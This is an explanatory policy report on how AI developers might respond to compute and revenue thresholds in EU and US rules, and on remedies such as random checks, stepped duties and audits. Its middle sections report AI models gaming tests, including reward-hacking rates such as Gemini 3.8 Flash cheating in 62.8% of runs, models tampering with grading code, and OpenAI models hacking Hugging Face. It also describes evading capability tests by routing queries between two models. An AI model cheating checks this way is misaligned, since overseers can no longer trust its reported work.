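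Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, but sets no formula. Raising it would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer developers. It would also remove the automatic safety duties from models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which are likely to become more capable as training methods improve. The Commission could still designate dangerous models individually, but its staff would first have to identify them.

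## What developers just below an AI threshold could be expected to do

No published study appears to measure how AI developers respond to being just below a threshold. The European Union's duties for the largest models took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later, so there has been little behaviour to study. Predictions have to rely on evidence from other fields, which all differ from AI in ways that could change the result.

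### Stopping a training run at the line

The closest precedent for avoidance is the Spanish firms that report revenue just under €6 million. An AI developer could stay below its threshold without hiding anything, by training a slightly smaller model. A developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but stopped at the European threshold of 10²⁵ would give up 17% of its planned compute.

The effect on the model is much smaller than 17%. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and the rest, called the reducible loss, falls slowly as compute grows. If reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, stopping at the threshold multiplies it by 1.2 to the power 0.05, or 1.009, which is a rise of about 0.9%.

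| Compute planned | Share given up by stopping at 10²⁵ | Rise in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 17% | 0.9% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 3.5% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 80% | 8.4% |
| 10²⁶ | 90% | 12.2% |

The exponent is an assumption, and a small change in loss can matter more for some tasks than for others. But with any similarly low exponent, a developer just above the threshold can get below it with little increase in loss, and spend less on compute.

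A developer that limits training to stay below the threshold may even recover the lost ability after release, by letting the model do more computation per answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times as much computation per answer. The EU counts only computation before release, so this extra computation would not move the model over the threshold. However, the developer would pay for it with every answer, rather than once as with training.

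Competition is probably the main limit on avoidance. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. If a developer on that path planned 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year, it would plan about 5 × 10²⁵ next year, and staying at the threshold would then raise its reducible loss by about 8%. Avoidance is therefore more likely to delay crossing the threshold by one model than to prevent it. Similarly, most of the Spanish firms just below the revenue threshold were no longer just below it a year later.

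A developer that stays just below the threshold still has documentation and copyright duties, and the Commission can still designate its model as posing a systemic risk, though this is less of a deterrent if the AI Office doesn't notice the model. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly saves little by staying below the threshold, so those that choose to stay below it may tend to be the ones that do the least safety work.

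Developers have less reason to stay below the American thresholds, because crossing the compute threshold alone exposes them to no civil penalties. A company near the revenue threshold would have to turn away customers to stay under it, which would probably be worse for the company than publishing a safety framework.

Capability thresholds allow a different kind of avoidance. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that a provider can sometimes pass a regulator's tests without improving its models, by switching at random between two models that would each fail.

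Suppose extra safeguards apply to any product that scores above 50 on a hacking or biology test. One model scores 60 on hacking and 30 on biology, and another scores 30 on hacking and 60 on biology. A product that sends each question to one of them at random averages 45 on both tests, yet a user who keeps asking can get the full ability of either model. Singh and colleagues' theory is about whether a provider passes or fails rather than which tier it enters, but the same method would work with tiers. A regulator could counter it by testing each model separately, if it has access to them.

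In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) predicts much wider gaming, with companies splitting up or rebranding high-risk systems and shifting the harm to places where nobody monitors it. Paz offers no data. The Spanish evidence supports a milder prediction, since about two-thirds of the firms expected just above the revenue line were still there.

### Would bunching show up in public data?

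If developers stop short of 10²⁵ FLOP, an unusually large number of models should fall just below it. Nobody seems to have tested for this, and public data could not yet show whether it is happening.

There are too few models to show whether developers are stopping just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, two of which had passed 10²⁶. If the other 28 or so are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about two fall between 1 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, and at the same density about three would fall between 0.8 and 1 × 10²⁵. If the developers of those two models had stopped just below the threshold, there would be five models in the lower range instead of three, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

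Avoidance will be easier to detect when there are more models. The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶. By the same calculation, full avoidance would raise the count just below the threshold from about 8 to about 15, which researchers would notice if they knew each model's compute exactly.

Outside observers usually have to estimate a model's training compute. If their estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵. The band just below the threshold covers only about a sixth of that range, so if developers trained seven extra models in that band, only about one would have an estimate that fell there. The absence of visible bunching is therefore almost no evidence that developers ignore the threshold.

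The AI Office could gather much better evidence because it can ask providers for the compute figures they must record. It could also ask how much compute a developer had planned to use, because a run that stopped early at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be stronger evidence of avoidance than any count of finished models.

### One developer, several models

A developer with one model above the threshold and several below it has the same problem as an auditor with one client that inspectors will probably choose. It might move its best safety testers to the model above the threshold, as Bhaskar's theory suggests, and test the others less well.

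The comparison could fail because an auditor's clients are separate companies, while a developer's models often share training data, safety methods and code. A fix for the large model may improve the small one at no extra cost. OSHA's inspections similarly reduced injuries at uninspected sites run by the same firms.

Google's published safety testing can look uneven across models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the new flagship model of that name came with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for a smaller model, is short and mostly refers readers to the card for its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

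Google DeepMind ran new tests of harmful content on 3.8 Flash. It found slightly worse results in languages other than English, though its reviewers judged that most of the apparent failures were false alarms or minor. For the most severe risks, it relied on the older model's results. It concluded that 3.8 Flash had no meaningful new abilities in those areas and was therefore unlikely to reach any of the company's capability thresholds.

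Size may have little to do with this. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching several of its capability thresholds, which is a good reason to test it more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a larger model, also refers back to its predecessor's card, so the short cards may reflect small updates. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released a flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no model card, although a spokesperson said the company had tested it before release. The 3.8 Flash card also doesn't give the model's training compute, so the model could itself be above 10²⁵ FLOP.

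Differences in behaviour are just as hard to interpret. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to get a good score without doing the task. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

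Neon belongs to a newer generation, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes Google's continuing work to stop its models from fabricating results, so the gap between the two Google models doesn't necessarily reflect neglect of the smaller one. Neon also isn't Google's largest model. It sits between Carbon, for the hardest projects, and Hydrogen, for quick everyday work, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

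In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan points to training as a cause, since a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that grades the work. How often the models cheated varied sharply with how their developers had trained them after the initial training on text.

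Cheating rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but has an 11% cheating rate on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Small models aren't always less secure. A 2025 competition, which measured resistance to attackers rather than cheating, made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. The organisers found little connection between a model's size and its security, and Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the more robust (The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*).

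A fairer comparison would use Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen, which belong to the same generation, and would include how many hours Google spent testing each. Even then, researchers would need to know which are above the threshold.

### Scarce evaluators and small safety teams

Smaller American banks lost supervision hours when the Federal Reserve shifted its attention to the largest ones. Developers below an AI threshold could lose the attention of outside evaluators, but they can't lose inspections because they never had any.

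*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that probably only a few hundred people work full time at the specialist organisations that evaluate frontier AI, the most capable systems. These organisations choose their work partly by how risky a system seems and how much they expect to learn from it. If developers above the threshold need more evaluations, those below it may wait longer or get none.

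There are already signs of a gap in outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while companies such as Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. They also know of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. But developers choose whether to invite evaluators, so this pattern may reflect developers' reluctance as much as neglect by evaluators. Several of these companies have also trained very large models, so they are poor examples of a lower tier.

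Anxiety is the most speculative of the possible effects. Bhaskar's experiment gave only weak evidence that expecting an inspection harms judgement, and a small developer with a single model below the threshold has no closely watched work to distract it.

A small team could still lose time if it doesn't know whether its model will cross the threshold. Suppose the main training run will use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the reinforcement learning afterwards will add between 0.5 and 2 × 10²⁴. The total could be as low as 9.5 × 10²⁴ or as high as 1.1 × 10²⁵, and only the higher figure would bring the heavier duties. A team of four would have to prepare evaluations and security plans it may not need, or risk having to produce them in a hurry. If Bhaskar is right that inspection does harm mainly when people are already stretched, small teams would be the place to look for that harm, but nobody has published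 measurements of their stress or error rates.

### Reasons to improve without an inspector

Publicity reaches developers on both sides of a threshold. OSHA's press releases influenced other employers, and the AI incidents of 2026 received far more publicity than an OSHA fine in Moline. A small developer that read about OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face might well have checked its own test environments. However, the employers deterred by OSHA's publicity could be inspected and fined themselves, which is less true of AI developers below the thresholds.

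Customers may matter more. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter, who says companies that host a freely available model themselves want to know that it is reasonably well behaved by default. Kolter hopes public rankings will start a "race to the top". This is plausible, since similar rivalry may explain the gains among the better Kenyan clinics.

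Pressure from customers should work best against faults that hurt the customers themselves. A company that pays for an agent to fix software loses money if the agent fakes the result. The company has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon, which is the kind of risk legislators wrote the thresholds to address.

Insurers could take such risks into account if they had to pay for the damage. But Brundage and colleagues report that some now exclude harm from AI altogether because they lack the data to price it. Audits could supply that data, and insurers might then charge careless developers more, however much compute they used for training.

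The EU's code of practice reaches fewer developers just below the threshold than its name suggests, because a developer with no systemic-risk duties gains little from making promises about systemic risk. Signatories must get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, and in return regulators presume that they comply with the Act. A developer that expects to cross the threshold soon might still sign early to prepare.

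Staff also put pressure on developers, as they seem to have done on employers after OSHA's press releases. AI safety specialists are scarce, so they can leave a careless company more easily than most factory workers can. Those who move from a large developer to a small one bring the large developer's methods with them. Auditors who work for several companies can also spread good practice, including to developers of less capable models that will face similar risks later.

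### Should regulators do anything about it?

One view is that thresholds exist so that developers below them can be treated lightly. A threshold spares small developers work that would prevent little harm, and it lets a small agency concentrate on the companies that could do the most damage. On this view, a developer that stops at 10²⁵ FLOP has done what the law encourages, because it has built a less capable model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a threshold set well below the frontier would be the most cautious choice but could burden developers unnecessarily.

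This argument is strong as long as models trained with more compute are more dangerous. Less testing below the threshold then saves effort and does little harm, as seems to be true of lighter supervision for well-rated banks. The argument weakens as better methods and longer computation per answer let models below the threshold do what only larger ones could do before. The regulator then needs a way to notice that models in the lower tier have become more dangerous, even if it keeps the duties there light.

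Random checks could cover the lower tier at low cost. Testing a released model through its public interface needs no confidential access and takes little of the developer's time. Gray Swan already does this for many models and says it funds the work itself. A regulator that picked six of 60 lower-tier developers at random each year would give each a 10% chance of a check and get an unbiased sample of the whole tier.

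The tests may deter little, because they would reveal nothing about a developer's security or its use of unreleased models. Checks of compute records would need more access but would address misreporting directly. The AI Office would also have to find staff for random checks, which would take time away from its work on OpenAI and Google.

### Duties that rise in steps

Phasing in the duties over several thresholds would weaken the motive for avoidance. Suppose the duties above 10²⁵ FLOP cost a developer €4 million a year. A developer planning to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would save the full €4 million by staying just below the threshold. If the regulator split the duties into four parts of €1 million each, starting at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same reduction would save only €1 million.

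Google DeepMind does something similar with its own capability thresholds. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, the company added "tracked" levels in 2026, which trigger some assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. This gives its safety staff time to prepare, which SVB's supervisors did not have when the bank suddenly changed tier.

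The cost falls on developers who previously had no extra duties. In the example, a developer that uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP now pays €1 million. Four thresholds are also harder to explain than one, and each could cause a little bunching just below it.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a different second threshold, for models that gain a lot from extra computation per answer. The full rules would apply to any model above 10²⁶ FLOP of initial training, and to models above a lower level, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, if the developer had trained them to use the extra computation well. The lower threshold might soon become the only one that matters, because developers now sell even mid-sized models with adjustable levels of thinking.

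### Triggers based on the company

A regulator could instead decide which companies to cover and then apply its rules to all their models. A covered company would gain nothing by keeping a model at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have less reason to neglect its smaller models. The revenue thresholds in California and New York already do part of this, but only for developers that also have a model above 10²⁶ operations.

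Brundage and colleagues give a further reason to look at the whole company. Risk also comes from its security, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions, and a model can do harm without being released. Tests of one model at a time miss most of this.

Covering everything need not mean testing everything. Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of internal audit, which a company's own auditors would carry out for its board:

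| What auditors examine | Cost | Disruption to releases | How fast the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities and behaviour | High | High | Fast |
| Surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring | Medium | Medium | Moderately fast |
| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Low | Low | Slowly |

A governance audit is cheap and benefits small models as well as large ones, but it can't show whether a particular model is dangerous. Gomez and colleagues also want auditors to plan their work by risk instead of visiting each part of the company in turn. That is sensible with limited staff, but it recreates a less-inspected lower tier inside the company, and the team behind a low-risk model could soon learn that auditors rarely come.

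Companies can avoid these triggers too, for example by splitting in two, as some Spanish firms did, although the American laws guard against this by counting affiliates' revenue. A trigger based on research spending would catch well-funded companies that sell little, but it would lead to more arguments over what counts as research. A large company with one modest model might face duties designed for leading developers.

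### Wider auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine every frontier developer, with access to confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is roughly the best of current practice, auditors test particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The proposal recommends the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the next level up, with deeper access and a review of the whole company, for the most advanced.

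A rule could define the frontier by ability instead of compute, covering any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. To avoid an audit, a developer would then have to stay more than a year behind its competitors, a far greater sacrifice than a 0.9% rise in reducible loss. The rule would also still work as training methods became more efficient.

A developer couldn't be sure in advance which side of the threshold it would be on, because the threshold moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. A specialised model could also be dangerous in biology but score too poorly on general tests to cross the threshold. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single threshold has problems, and that cruder measures such as compute are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

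The paper acknowledges that some small start-ups might drop a product because they couldn't afford even a basic audit. It also warns that audit firms might produce poor audits if demand grew faster than the supply of skilled auditors, and that auditors paid by the companies they examine have a motive to be lenient. It suggests a body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors, and research into having insurers or regulators pay them. That body would have to choose which audits to inspect, so it could face the same problem that auditors have with low-risk clients.

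The proposal would also miss many of the developers this debate is about. It deals with companies that keep their models' weights private, and Brundage and colleagues say only part of it applies to those that publish them. Anyone can modify a published model, including by removing its safeguards, so auditing the developer would reveal little about how people later use the model.
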